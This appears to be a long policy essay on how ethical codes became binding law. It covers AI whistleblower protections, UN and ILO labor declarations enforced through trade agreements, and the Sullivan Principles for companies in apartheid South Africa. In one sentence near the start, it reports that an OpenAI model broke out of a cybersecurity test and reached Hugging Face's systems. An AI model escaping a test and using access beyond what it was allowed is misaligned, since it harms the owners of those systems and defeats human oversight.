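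**Professional history and norms.** Medicine has had centuries to work out what a good doctor does. AI developers come from many fields, and the main codes in computing are short and abstract. Mittelstadt cited a study that found the code of the Association for Computing Machinery, one of the largest computing societies, had little effect on engineers' decisions. He thought AI had not been through the kind of failure that forces a profession to define its duties, though it may have had one since. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes how an OpenAI model broke out of a cybersecurity test and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It is too early to tell whether developers will treat that as a turning point.

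Hospitals put ethical principles into practice through ethics committees, accreditation and a stock of precedents. In 2019, methods for building values into software had mostly been tried in universities. Since then, leading developers have written safety frameworks for their own models, and California can now fine the largest developers for breaking theirs. But no outsider has to approve a training run at an American AI company, whereas a research review board must approve a study before it starts, and at least one board member must come from outside the institution.

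A negligent doctor can be sued for malpractice or lose their license, but a computing society can only expel a member, who can keep working. Mittelstadt proposed licensing the developers of high-risk systems, perhaps starting with facial recognition for the police. Anyone in the United States can still build AI without a license. States have instead given prosecutors some power over AI companies and protected some workers who report them.

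The history of research ethics suggests that the last two conditions matter more than the first two. The doctors who ran the Tuskegee syphilis study belonged to an old profession with a shared aim and well-known norms, yet the study continued for 25 years after the Nuremberg judgment. It ended because someone told the press, and review boards with the power to stop research came afterwards. This fits a meta-analysis cited by Mittelstadt, which found that codes had no discernible effect on unethical behavior unless organizations enforced them and made them part of their culture.

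### Protection for AI workers who report dangers

In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI, risked losing nearly $2 million in equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage, according to Sayidali and colleagues. That June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter that confidentiality agreements kept them quiet. Ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help them because those laws protect reports of lawbreaking, and many of the dangers they feared were legal. Pierce had faced a similar difficulty because Ortho had broken no law.

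California addressed part of this in SB 53, which became law in September 2025. A developer of the most powerful models may not punish a "covered employee" for reporting "a specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has done nothing illegal. The employee can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a manager. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel and update the person who made the report every month on the investigation.

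The act also makes retaliation easier to prove. Once a worker shows that the report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Motives are often disputed. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a safety executive who had recently objected to a product launch and raised concerns about children's safety. The company said she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies. Her concerns would probably not have counted as a catastrophic risk, which the act defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds.

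The definition of a covered employee, someone "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of critical safety incidents, is also unclear. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, it could include everyone who works on information security or only a few members of a safety team. The institute adds that a risk of 49 deaths apparently falls below the law's threshold, and that the state fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, although a worker can also sue for damages. Legislators removed contractors from the bill before it passed, according to a California Legislature analysis, even though AI companies often hire contractors to test models for dangers.

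*California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticizes the late amendments that narrowed who qualifies for protection, but "illusion" goes too far. California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports a violation of SB 53, such as a large developer's misleading statement about catastrophic risk or its failure to follow its own safety framework. This protection may be more useful than the catastrophic risk clause, because it is easier to show that a company broke a published promise than that its model might kill more than 50 people.

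But SB 53's new provisions protect workers who report a danger, not those who stop work on a lawful project they consider dangerous, as Pierce did. The provisions also would not cover someone who went to a reporter, as Buxtun did.

New York's law is broader. It already covers contractors and reports of a danger to public health or safety, and serious harm to one person can be enough. In September 2026, the state's attorney general, Letitia James, invited AI workers to report unsafe practices through an anonymous portal, according to *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026). From January 1, 2027, she can also sue large developers that violate the state's new RAISE Act, which requires them to disclose their safety measures and report incidents quickly.

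Federal law still protects AI whistleblowers only in some cases. Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* notes that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act may cover employees of publicly traded companies, but only if their report concerns something like securities fraud. Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would protect reports of a "substantial and specific" danger, with no threshold of 50 deaths. Federal law has used the "substantial and specific" standard for government employees for decades. Under the bill, a worker who suffered retaliation could get the job back with double back pay, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*, which listed the bill as still in committee in June 2026.

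That month Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defense bill. Sayidali and colleagues considered this the proposal's best chance of a vote. They praised the amendment for adding contractors, although Luskin's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* described the original bill as already covering them. Even this standard might not have protected Pierce, who thought the saccharin was an unnecessary risk but had testified that she didn't know whether it was dangerous.

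## International declarations that became treaty and trade obligations

To make an international declaration binding, governments must agree on its principles and then agree to be bound by them, whereas American courts and regulators could adopt a professional code without the agreement of other countries. Many governments have stopped after agreeing on the principles. With labor rights, governments have gone further in two main ways. They can rewrite a declaration as a treaty and ratify it, or sign a trade agreement that incorporates the declaration by reference and attaches a penalty for violations. National legislatures can also act alone, as some did with the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights.

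### From the Universal Declaration to the 1966 covenant

The UN General Assembly adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights on December 10, 1948, by 48 votes to none, with eight abstentions. Eleanor Roosevelt, who had chaired the drafting commission, told the assembly that it was not a treaty and did not "purport to be a statement of law." Article 23 covers work, pay and unions, and Article 24 covers rest and working hours. The wage clause in Article 23 includes the worker's family, which Leo's sentence about justice did not mention.

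Legal scholar Mary Ann Glendon argued in her 2003 article *The Forgotten Crucible* that Latin American delegates, whose constitutions drew partly on Catholic social teaching, supplied much of the language on work and family. This is plausible because the UN official who wrote the first draft worked from a collection of national constitutions. But socialists and unions also wanted pay that could support a family, so the papal contribution is as hard to isolate here as it was in Australia.

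Turning the declaration into treaties took 18 years. In 1952 the General Assembly decided to write two, largely because Western governments argued that states could respect free speech at once but needed time and money to provide social rights. The Assembly adopted the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights in December 1966. The covenant came into force in January 1976, after 35 states had ratified it.

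| Subject | Universal Declaration (1948) | Covenant (1966) |
|---|---|---|
| Wages | Pay that ensures the worker and family "an existence worthy of human dignity" | "Fair wages" and "a decent living for themselves and their families" |
| Equal pay | Equal pay for equal work | Equal pay for work of equal value |
| Hours | Reasonable limits and periodic paid holidays | The same, plus pay for public holidays |
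| Unions | A right to form and join them | The same, plus a right to strike within national law; states may restrict soldiers, police and civil servants |
| Unemployment | A right to protection against it | Steps toward full employment, and a general right to social security |

The covenant's list of rights is at least as generous as the declaration's, but Article 2 weakens the commitment to them. Each state promises only "to take steps," to the maximum of its available resources, toward "achieving progressively" the full realization of these rights, a standard lawyers call progressive realization.

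Suppose a country's legal minimum wage will feed one adult but not a family. That wage does not meet the worker's right under the declaration. Under the covenant, the government can answer that it is taking steps and can't yet afford more. This is hard to disprove because the covenant sets neither a wage nor a deadline. The drafters allowed gradual progress because a treaty that required decent pay everywhere at once would have put most poor countries in breach. But this allowance also protects governments that could do more and choose not to.

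Some labor rights were not weakened. States "undertake to ensure" union rights, which cost governments very little. In 1990 the UN committee that monitors the covenant listed union rights and equal pay among the provisions that courts could apply immediately. It also held that every state must provide at least a minimum level of each right from the start.

The committee mostly works by reviewing reports that governments write about themselves. Since 2013 individuals have been able to complain to it, but only about thirty of the more than 170 member states have accepted this procedure, and the committee's conclusions don't bind those states. The United States signed the covenant in 1977 but has never ratified it. Ireland ratified it in 1989 but did not make it part of domestic law, so an Irish worker can't sue under it, just as they can't sue under Article 45 of the constitution. Governments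 gave the covenant more obligation than the declaration, but little more precision and almost no delegation.

### The ILO declaration and the deal of May 2007

The International Labour Organization (ILO), created by the Treaty of Versailles in 1919, is now a UN agency with 187 member states. The preamble to its constitution lists "an adequate living wage" among its aims. Each state sends two government delegates, one employer delegate and one worker delegate to the ILO's annual conference. The conference adopts conventions, which bind only the states that ratify them, and has recently turned to standards for platform work.

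By the 1990s unions and some rich countries wanted the World Trade Organization to punish violations of labor rights. Many developing countries feared that this would become an excuse for tariffs. Trade ministers rejected the idea in 1996 and referred the matter to the ILO, which has no power over tariffs. In June 1998 the ILO conference adopted its Declaration on Fundamental Principles and Rights at Work by 273 votes to none, with 43 abstentions. It holds that every member, simply by belonging to the ILO, must respect four principles even if it has not ratified the conventions behind them:

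- freedom of association and collective bargaining
- an end to forced labor
- the abolition of child labor
- an end to discrimination at work

The conference added a safe and healthy workplace in 2022.

Wages and hours are missing from the ILO's 1998 Declaration on Fundamental Principles and Rights at Work, the one text meant to apply to every member country. The ILO had promised a living wage in 1919, but leaving it out made agreement easier, because a poor country can allow unions before it can afford higher wages. When governments later wrote the declaration into trade law, they therefore made the right to bargain for decent pay binding without guaranteeing decent pay.

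The United States took that step through a domestic political bargain. Democrats had won control of the House in November 2006, so President George W. Bush needed their votes for trade agreements with Peru, Panama, Colombia and South Korea. On May 10, 2007, his administration and the House leaders agreed that each country would have to adopt and maintain in law and practice the rights "as stated in" the ILO declaration.

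The penalties also grew. CAFTA, the 2004 agreement with Central America and the Dominican Republic, capped the fine for a labor violation at $15 million a year, adjusted for inflation, and put the money into a fund to improve labor conditions in the offending country. Under the 2007 deal, a labor complaint could lead to the same sanctions as a commercial one, including the return of tariffs.

The negotiators chose the ILO's declaration over its conventions because the United States had ratified only two of the eight conventions behind the declaration, and American business groups worried that the others would force changes to American law. A footnote in the agreements therefore limited the duty to the declaration. The declaration's vagueness, which would be a weakness in a statute, allowed a government to accept the text even though violating it could bring sanctions.

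### Guatemala: 74 workers and no effect on trade

The first labor case to reach a ruling under a trade agreement came under CAFTA, which predates the 2007 deal. CAFTA's members promised only to "strive to ensure" internationally recognized labor rights. Their enforceable duty was to apply their own labor laws.

In April 2008 the main American union federation and six Guatemalan workers' organizations complained that Guatemala was not enforcing its labor laws. The US government asked for a panel in August 2011, and the two governments then suspended the proceedings for almost two years while they negotiated. The panel ruled in June 2017, nine years after the complaint.

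The United States had to prove that Guatemala failed to enforce its labor laws through a "sustained or recurring course of action or inaction" and "in a manner affecting trade." Guatemala thought the last phrase required evidence that prices or trade volumes had changed, while the United States thought a change in the conditions of competition was enough.

The CAFTA-DR panel rejected Guatemala's reading, partly because it would often make proof impossible. An employer may keep the money it saves by ignoring the law as profit instead of lowering prices, and trade volumes may stay the same because a foreign competitor cuts wages to keep its customers. The panel also had no power to make companies disclose their financial records. But it thought the American argument did too little to distinguish violations that affect trade from those that merely happen at an exporter.

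The panel decided that the test was whether the failure to enforce gave "some competitive advantage" to an employer engaged in trade. The United States could prove the advantage by inference, without quantifying it, but a failure might be too brief, too local or too small to meet the test.

In *The CAFTA Guatemala Labor Panel Report* (2017), the panel found that the United States had proved that Guatemala failed to make employers obey court orders at eight worksites, affecting 74 workers, but had not proved a recurring course of inaction that affected trade. Only one company, a garment maker, was found to have gained a competitive advantage, and one company was not enough to establish a recurring course. The United States also failed to prove that enough labor inspections were inadequate.

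According to ILRF's *Labor Experts Censure “Wrong Turn” in CAFTA Arbitration Decision*, three labor experts objected that two of the three panelists were trade lawyers with no labor expertise, and called the ruling's analysis "divorced from labor law reality." That criticism fits the result better than the legal test, which was more generous than the one Guatemala wanted. The larger fault was in the treaty, because CAFTA's drafters made a violation depend on whether the employer gained a competitive advantage. If an employer fires a worker for joining a union and ignores an order to take him back, the worker's loss is the same with or without that advantage.

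The United States blacked out workers' names in its evidence because it feared employers would retaliate, and Guatemala complained that it couldn't check anonymous statements. A majority of the panel decided it had no authority to order the names disclosed, but one member thought withholding them violated due process.

*Leveraging Trade Agreements for Labor Law Enforcement*, an article in Georgetown's international law journal, concluded from the case that such clauses did not look promising. *Trade and labour linkages and the US–Guatemala panel report* (2021) pointed out that many other trade agreements use similar wording, so the problem extends well beyond Guatemala.

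### South Korea: a ruling without sanctions

The European Union's case against South Korea tested the ILO declaration itself. Their trade agreement, applied from 2011, committed both sides to respect the declaration's principles in law and practice and to make "continued and sustained efforts" to ratify the ILO's core conventions. By 2018 Korea had not ratified four of the eight.

Korean law did not count dismissed people, unemployed people or some self-employed people as workers, and a union that admitted them could lose its legal status. In 2013 the government took legal status away from a teachers' union with about 60,000 members because nine of them had been dismissed.

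Korea argued that its trade agreement with the EU covered labor rights only where they affected trade. The panel of experts disagreed in January 2021, because the labor clause referred to the duties of ILO membership, which apply regardless of trade. The panel found three provisions of Korea's union law inconsistent with freedom of association and accepted a fourth. It considered Korea's efforts to ratify ILO conventions slow but sufficient, since the agreement set no deadline.

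The labor chapter allowed only consultations and a panel's recommendations, so the EU could not impose tariffs or fines. Korea's parliament still amended the union law in December 2020, a month before the panel's ruling, and the government ratified three of the four missing conventions in April 2021. The EU's complaint was only part of the reason. President Moon Jae-in had promised ratification in 2017, Korean unions had wanted it for years, and the country's Supreme Court had ruled for the teachers in September 2020. The complaint probably helped Moon get a reluctant parliament to act.

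In 2022 the EU decided to seek sanctions in future trade agreements for serious violations of core labor rights, beginning with its agreement with New Zealand.

### Mexico: complaints against single factories

The United States-Mexico-Canada Agreement (USMCA), which replaced NAFTA in 2020, was partly a response to the Guatemalan case. The Congressional Research Service's *USMCA* (2026) explains that member countries must adopt the rights in the 1998 ILO declaration, along with "acceptable conditions of work" on minimum wages, hours and safety. A government accused of failing to enforce its labor law must now show that the failure did not affect trade or investment. This reverses the burden of proof that led the United States to lose the Guatemalan case in 2017.

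Mexico also promised specific reforms. For decades many Mexican workers had belonged to unions friendly to their employers, under contracts they had never voted on. A 2019 law required secret ballots on union leaders and contracts and created new labor courts. Brookings' *Assessing the USMCA Rapid Response Labor Mechanism in Mexico* (2026) traces the reform to a complaint that unions filed with the ILO in 2009, American pressure during an earlier trade negotiation, and a long campaign by independent Mexican unions. Mexico's reformers had wanted most of these changes for years, and the trade agreement gave them a deadline and a foreign ally.

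The rapid response mechanism lets the United States act against a single workplace. The 54th case, against Polygroup, a maker of plastic goods, shows how it works. On October 20, 2026, a union and 11 Polygroup workers complained that the company's plant in Chihuahua had interfered in union activities and threatened to dismiss people for taking part, according to El Economista's *EU activa el Mecanismo Laboral de Respuesta Rápida del T-MEC contra Polygroup* (2026). The procedure then runs as follows:

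1. An American interagency committee has 30 days to decide whether there is enough credible evidence. In Polygroup's case it decided that there was.
2. The United States asks Mexico to review the case and can suspend the final settlement of customs duties on the plant's goods. The goods still enter the country, but the importer may owe more later.
3. Mexico has 10 days to decide whether to investigate and 45 days to finish.
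4. If Mexico finds a violation, the two governments have 10 days to agree on a remedy.
5. If they disagree, the United States can request a panel of labor experts. If it wins, it can raise tariffs on the plant's goods or impose other penalties, and it can eventually block imports from repeat offenders.

A complaint can target a plant in a covered industry if the plant's goods or services cross the border or compete with American ones. Agriculture is excluded. The complainant does not have to prove a national pattern or a competitive advantage.

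The number of cases varies by source and date. The Congressional Research Service put it at about 40 in August 2026, and El Economista put it at 54 in November. The November 12 figures from Mexico's labor ministry, reported in La Capital's *STPS defiende avances del T-MEC y rechaza interpretación de casos* (2026), may include some Canadian requests. Of 52 cases, the ministry had finished investigating 49. It found no sign of a violation in 14 of those, and 33 cases were closed.

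Some workers have gained a great deal. The US trade office reports that in an early case, a company paid more than $600,000 in back pay to at least 154 dismissed workers (USTR, 2024). Workers at General Motors' 6,500-employee plant in Silao used the mechanism to get a fair vote on their contract, then formed an independent union that won an 8.5 percent raise. Brookings reports that by September 2024, cases in the car industry had led to eight major union contracts covering 21,348 workers, with raises averaging 8.5 percent when inflation was 5.5 percent.

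Most remedies are more modest. The car parts maker Yazaki settled in August 2026 after taking steps that included a statement of neutrality between unions and a policy on the rights of minority unions, according to USTR's *United States Announces Successful Resolution of Rapid Response Labor Mechanism Matter* (2026). The United States then resumed settling duties on Yazaki's goods. Workers at another car parts plant, VU Manufacturing, filed two successful petitions, but the company, already close to bankruptcy, shut the factory.

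El Economista's *Concluye plan de reparación en 4 de 52 casos del T-MEC* (2026) found that the labor ministry had reported completed repair plans in only four of 52 cases. The ministry objected that many cases properly end in other ways. This is fair, since a company can fix the problem during the investigation or turn out to have done nothing wrong. Brookings provides a better measure, finding that workers gained a new union or a new or revised contract in 11 of the 32 cases concluded by August 2025.

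The mechanism has also slowed. El Economista's *Mecanismo Laboral del T-MEC triplica sus tiempos y acumula récord histórico* (2026) calculated that the two cases filed in 2021 took 62 and 133 days to close, while some filed in 2024 took as long as 580 days.

Panels add to the delay. *Mexico prevails in first USMCA RRM panel decision* (Kagan, 2024) reports that the United States lost the first panel case in April 2024. The case concerned a mine where a strike had begun in 2007, long before the reforms that the mechanism is meant to enforce. In August 2025 a panel found that Atento, a call center company, had denied its workers' rights. *USMCA Rapid Response Labor Mechanism Panel Finds Denial of Rights by Atento* (USTR, 2025) called this the first successful labor case under any trade agreement's dispute mechanism. That is true only if cases that cannot lead to penalties are excluded, because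 the EU had already won a labor case against Korea.

The second American win concerned Camino Rojo, a gold and zinc mine in Zacatecas. The U.S. Department of Labor's *US gets 2nd win in front of US-Mexico-Canada Agreement panel* describes evidence that the mine had hired a known drug trafficker, and that armed people broke up union meetings and threatened to kill workers who would not accept the company's preferred union. The RRM panel dates the miners' petition to June 24, 2024, and the Labor Department announced the win 21 months later, on March 27, 2026. This was much faster than in Guatemala, but still a long wait for workers facing death threats.

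### Protectionism and the effect on practice

The oldest objection to these clauses is that rich countries use them to keep out cheap goods. The ILO's members shared this worry in 1998 and wrote into the declaration that nobody should use labor standards "for protectionist trade purposes."

Critics have several grounds for seeing the Mexican mechanism as protection for American industry. In its announcement about Camino Rojo, the Labor Department emphasized American jobs and unfair competition, and a Mexican consultancy cited by Opportimes (2026) considers the mechanism part of American industrial policy. Mexico can bring a case against an American workplace only if the case involves an enforced order of the US labor board, and it has never brought one. The agreement's rules for cars support the same criticism. A vehicle avoids tariffs only if 40 to 45 percent of its value comes from plants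 that pay an average of at least $16 an hour, far more than Mexican car workers usually earn. Trade negotiators set that figure without basing it on a study of what a Mexican family needs.

Employers also complain about the procedure. At a union convention covered by El Economista's *Patrones y sindicatos urgen una revisión trilateral para el Mecanismo Laboral* (2026), the employers' lawyer Juan Carlos de la Vega objected that companies don't receive a copy of a confidential complaint and that investigators rely on screenshots taken out of context. Guatemala made the same complaint about anonymous evidence. It is reasonable, though workers who fear dismissal have good reason to stay anonymous. Some union leaders there agreed with de la Vega, but the convention's host was the Confederation of Mexican Workers, a traditional federation that independent unions are trying to displace, so their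 agreement doesn't show that workers in general share his view.

Some cases have led to remedies without a proven violation. Mexico's investigators found no evidence that Corporación de Occidente, a company in Jalisco, had dismissed people for union reasons. After talks between the two governments, the company still offered to rehire seven people and to reinstate or compensate five more. An employer could call that extortion, while a union could answer that Mexico's investigators had missed something. The Maquila Solidarity Network's *Improved protections for labour rights must be included in the trade negotiations* criticizes investigations as flawed.

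The protectionist motive is probably real, since it helps explain why American politicians fund enforcement abroad. But that doesn't mean the clauses work as trade barriers. Mexican unions bring many of the complaints, and the mechanism hasn't stopped the loss of American factory jobs or narrowed the wage gap between the two countries. Australia's living wage also began in a tariff law, and families there still benefited from it.

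Broader studies find little sign of lost trade. *Labor Clauses in Trade Agreements*, a 2022 article by the economists Céline Carrère and Marcelo Olarreaga and the political scientist Damian Raess, found that the clauses had no effect on trade on average, and that exports from low-income countries rose under some agreements with richer partners. A 2016 ILO report estimated that agreements with labor clauses raised trade by 28 percent and those without them by 26 percent. The ILO has an interest in that result, but the independent 2022 article also found no loss of trade on average.

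The clauses' effect on working conditions is less certain. Moonhawk Kim's 2012 article *Ex Ante Due Diligence* found that countries tended to improve labor rights before signing an agreement with the United States, in order to qualify. Mexico fits this pattern, since it passed its labor law in 2019 while the US Congress was still deciding whether to approve the new agreement. The pattern suggests that a government has the most influence over a partner's labor laws before it ratifies an agreement.

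A 2023 paper by Ryan Abman and colleagues is more discouraging. They found that teenagers worked less and got more schooling after trade agreements without child labor clauses, but not after agreements with them. A likely explanation is that a ban lowers what children can earn, so poor families need more of their children's work to get by. The result concerns only child labor, and a right to form unions doesn't carry the same danger. Still, it is a good reason not to assume that a clause helps the people it is meant to protect.

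The effects in Mexico are real but small. The American government estimated that 42,000 workers had benefited by January 2025, and de la Vega put the number covered by all the cases at about 70,000 in December 2026. Mexico has more than 5 million manufacturing workers. Some employers have probably behaved better to avoid a complaint, but Brookings found no sign of this in national wages, and traditional unions still control most unionized workplaces.

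The mechanism's future is uncertain. In July 2026 the United States refused to renew the agreement in its current form, although Mexico and Canada were willing. The agreement stays in force until 2036, with annual reviews. ICPA's *Labor* (2026), a trade association's guide to the talks, reported in October that labor was on the formal agenda but the rules had not changed. Independent unions want to extend the mechanism and speed up its panels. De la Vega wants every complaint to go through a Mexican agency first, which would return the first decision to the domestic institutions that the mechanism was designed to check.

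## Voluntary company codes that legislatures made compulsory

Employers sign voluntary codes themselves, whereas trade agreements bind governments, which then have to deal with employers. A legislature that later decides to regulate those employers therefore has a text that many of them have already signed. In 1977, for example, twelve companies signed the Sullivan Principles, a code for American companies in South Africa under apartheid. Congress made a version of the code compulsory in 1986, but the same act ruled out any fine for failing to follow it.

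### A minister on General Motors' board

Leon Sullivan was a Black Baptist minister in Philadelphia who had organized boycotts of businesses that would not hire Black workers and then founded a job training program. General Motors, under pressure to appoint Black directors, invited him to join its board. According to *Monitoring Multinationals*, a sociologist's study of the code (Seidman, 2003), an Episcopal bishop asked shareholders at Sullivan's first meeting as a director, in May 1971, to vote for the company to leave South Africa. Sullivan sided with the bishop against the rest of the board, but the resolution got 1.29 percent of the votes.

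Sullivan gradually moved toward reforming the companies where they were. In January 1976 he invited 19 executives, including the heads of IBM and General Motors, to help him design a code. American businessmen hoped that a code would reduce the pressure from activists and ward off a law limiting their investments, but they insisted that he could not expect them to break South African law. The code he released on March 1, 1977, asked for six things:

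- no racial segregation in eating, comfort and work facilities
- equal and fair employment practices
- equal pay for equal or comparable work
- training to prepare nonwhite workers for supervisory, administrative, clerical and technical jobs
- more nonwhite managers and supervisors
- better housing, transport, schooling, recreation and health care for employees outside work

Sullivan's code left out unions, apparently because several important companies refused to include them. Sullivan also did not ask companies to defy the laws that reserved many skilled jobs for whites.

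Investors soon gave companies a strong reason to sign. In June 1976 police had fired on a student demonstration in Soweto, a Black township outside Johannesburg, and the uprising that followed revived the American protest movement. By the spring of 1977, students were occupying university buildings to demand that their universities sell shares in companies with South African operations. Harvard and others compromised by keeping shares only in companies that could show they were promoting reform. Sullivan's new code was the only available way to identify these companies, and pension funds, cities and state legislatures later used it for the same purpose.

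Sullivan kept adding to the code. He added union rights in 1979, and the version that Sullivan (1985) sent to a congressman was the fourth expansion, dated November 1984. It required companies to set minimum pay "well above" the local minimum living level and to support Black workers' freedom to move in search of work and "the ending of all apartheid laws." The first version had stayed within South African law, but signatories were now supposed to campaign against those laws.

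### How many companies signed

Published counts for 1985 alone range from 112 to 178. Most of them are consistent once they are put in order of date.

The Sullivan Principles had 146 signatories in 1983, according to Huber (1984), *For U.S. Firms in South Africa, The Threat of Coercive Sullivan Principles*, a critical report for the conservative Heritage Foundation. Sullivan's organization removed 30 of them that year, mostly for not reporting or not paying the annual fee, and five more companies joined over the next year. That left 121 in September 1984, close to the 128 that Sullivan gave in November. The Los Angeles Times' *More U.S. Firms Join Opposition to Apartheid* reported that another 20 to 25 companies signed between October 1984 and the following March, bringing the total to nearly 150. Multinational Monitor reported 157 in June 1985. By October, 178 of the roughly 284 American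 companies in South Africa had signed, according to Branaman (1987), *Sanctions Against South Africa*, a report for Congress.

Seidman's figure of 112 signatories out of 250 companies in 1985 is the outlier. It is close to the 116 left after the removals of 1983, so it is probably an older count. Estimates of how many American companies operated in South Africa also range from 250 to 350, partly because some were leaving.

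The corrected figures show that about 50 companies signed the code in the year before October 1985, after several years of slow growth. Congress came close to making the code compulsory that same year.

### What the grades measured

Sullivan hired Arthur D. Little, a Massachusetts consulting firm, to monitor the signatories. The firm at first planned to publish only a combined report, but investors choosing between companies needed separate results, so it began to grade companies individually. In October 1985 it rated 36 companies as making good progress and 89 as making progress, and told 21 to be more active. The remaining signatories received none of these grades.

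According to Huber, signatories completed a 55-page questionnaire with more than 100 questions and paid annual fees of $1,000 to $7,000, which one company called "low-grade blackmail."

Seidman found that Arthur D. Little did no research of its own on how signatories behaved. South African managers filled in the forms and sent them to the firm. Outside auditors confirmed some items, such as payroll, but the companies themselves reported the numbers of job openings, trainees and Black employees. Auditors fully verified the figures for only one principle, on spending in local communities. Seidman mistakenly calls Arthur D. Little an accounting firm, but this doesn't affect her objection to the source of the data.

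Managers soon learned what raised a grade, and many companies tied their bonuses to it. By the mid-1980s signatories were competing to pay for classrooms and ambulances and giving less attention to desegregation and promotion. Nobody checked whether the gifts did any good. Huber, who opposed making the code compulsory, reported much the same problem. The criticism is probably sound, since critics with such different politics agreed on it. Sal Marzullo, the Mobil executive who chaired the signatories' own organization, told Huber that companies should earn points for providing qualified teachers as well as new classrooms.

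Even the total spent is uncertain. Seidman gives just over $15 million for 1977 to mid-1985, but the signatories claimed to have spent $22.4 million in 1983 alone.

Arthur D. Little's monitors also never consulted workers, unions, employee committees or the communities that received the money. As far as Seidman could tell, the firm never monitored the principle on union rights. In 1985 Hewlett-Packard argued that it should not have to recognize a union in South Africa because it recognized none anywhere. That October, the *List of Signatory Companies by Rating Category* placed the company in its top category.

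The measured results of the Sullivan Principles were modest. The share of supervisors who were not white rose from 3 to 16 percent between 1977 and 1993, and there is no evidence that the gap between average Black and white wages narrowed. Seidman writes that "The what?" was the most common answer when people asked Black union activists about the principles in the mid-1980s.

Some unionists did know the code and used it. *An Exercise in the Art of the Possible* (2023), a history based partly on interviews with former workers and organizers, describes how unions targeted factories owned by multinationals because allies abroad could put pressure on the parent company. Pat Horn, who taught literacy to factory workers, recalled that employees of American companies generally fared better than those of South African ones. But Nelson Mthombeni, the president of a textile workers' union, complained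 that some American companies used the code to keep unions out by telling workers that the canteens were integrated and there was no discrimination. Both accounts are plausible, since unions could cite the code to an American head office while local managers cited the integrated canteens to workers.

### Sections 207 and 208

Sullivan wanted a law long before he got one. In 1981 he asked a House subcommittee to make the principles mandatory, saying "companies have no social conscience; they have balance sheets." In his 1985 letter he asked Congress to give the principles "teeth," including embargoes and the loss of government contracts. General Motors responded to the early proposals by calling the principles "all the more impressive because of their voluntary nature," and a Ford executive called one bill a "bureaucratic monstrosity."

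In August 1985, negotiators from both houses agreed on a bill that would have required every American company in South Africa to implement the code. A Senate filibuster delayed it. On September 9, President Ronald Reagan tried to head off the bill by signing an executive order that ended government trade assistance for companies that did not apply the principles, which gave the code its first federal legal force. A year later, Congress passed the *Comprehensive Anti-Apartheid Act of 1986* (1986), overriding Reagan's veto by 313 to 83 in the House and 78 to 21 in the Senate, according to Branaman.

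Section 207 required any American person or company that employed more than 25 people in South Africa to "take the necessary steps" to implement the version of Sullivan's code in section 208, whether or not they had signed the original. The two versions differed in several ways.

| Subject | Sullivan's code, November 1984 | Section 208, October 1986 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal pay | Equal pay for "equal or comparable work" | One pay system for all, regardless of race |
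| Minimum pay | "Well above" the local minimum living level | Based on the local minimum level, taking account of employees' and families' needs |
| Training and promotion | Two principles, each with detailed steps | More disadvantaged workers in better jobs, by "appropriate means" |
| Unions | Black workers' right to form or join unions, with protection from victimization | Every employee's right to form, join or assist a union without reprisal, or to refrain |
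| Life outside work | Programs for specific needs, such as housing and health care | "Reasonable steps" to improve employees' lives |
| Opposing apartheid | Support the end of all apartheid laws | Companies "should seek to comply," with no duty to do so |

The union clause closely follows the wording of the U.S. National Labor Relations Act, including the right to stay out of a union, and is broader than anything in the 1977 code.

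The pay clause is more surprising because, unlike the federal minimum wage of 1938, it required employers to take family needs into account. This is close to Leo's living wage as later popes understood it, although Congress set no amount and weakened Sullivan's "well above" to "based on."

Section 603 then removed most of the requirement's force by stating that nothing in the section authorized "any penalty for failure to implement the Code of Conduct." A company that ignored the code, for example by keeping segregated toilets, could lose only the government's help in dealing with foreign governments and buyers over its exports. Reagan's order already contained a similar penalty. Companies could, however, be fined $10,000 for an untrue or misleading report, and a willful one could bring a fine of up to $1 million or two years in prison.

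The code barely qualifies as a binding rule, because the only legal consequence of breaking it was losing export help. A company that never asked for such help could legally ignore it. Congress also didn't create an inspectorate for the code. According to GAO's *South Africa* (1987), the act's main enforcers were the Customs Service and the Commerce Department, which investigated illegal imports and exports.

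The duty lasted less than eight years. According to the U.S. Code's *Anti-Apartheid Program* (2020), Congress repealed most of the act on November 23, 1993, but kept the code of conduct in force until a government elected by voters of all races took office. The president certified on June 8, 1994, that this had happened.

Sullivan had given up on the code long before then. In May 1985 he said he would call for all American companies to leave South Africa if apartheid did not end within two years, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *The Sullivan Principles* (1986). It did not, and he did so in 1987. So for most of the time his code was compulsory, he thought the companies should not be in the country. In 1999 he launched a worldwide code, *The Global Sullivan Principles* (1999), whose introduction describes it as "aspirational" and "succinct (rather than detailed or highly prescriptive)."

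### Did the code prepare the law or hold it off?

People who expect voluntary codes to lead to law argue that a code gives legislators a tested text and shows that companies can operate under it. Companies that already comply may also want their competitors to face the same costs. Skeptics think companies adopt codes to persuade legislators that no law is needed.

The wording of the act supports the first view. Congress took most of its code from Sullivan, and the passage on opposing apartheid follows his 1984 text almost line by line. By then most American companies in South Africa had signed, so in practice the new duty mainly affected the minority that had not.

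But the companies' motives fit the second view. Some had hoped to ward off legislation from the start. In March 1984 Secretary of State George Shultz warned executives that many Americans wanted to force companies to accept a modified version of the code, and urged those that had not signed to do so "without delay." Huber explains that the State Department wanted to keep the code out of a pending bill. Few companies responded at first. When signings picked up a year later, the Arthur D. Little executive in charge of the grades said that some companies were "feeling the pressure of all the bills introduced in Congress."

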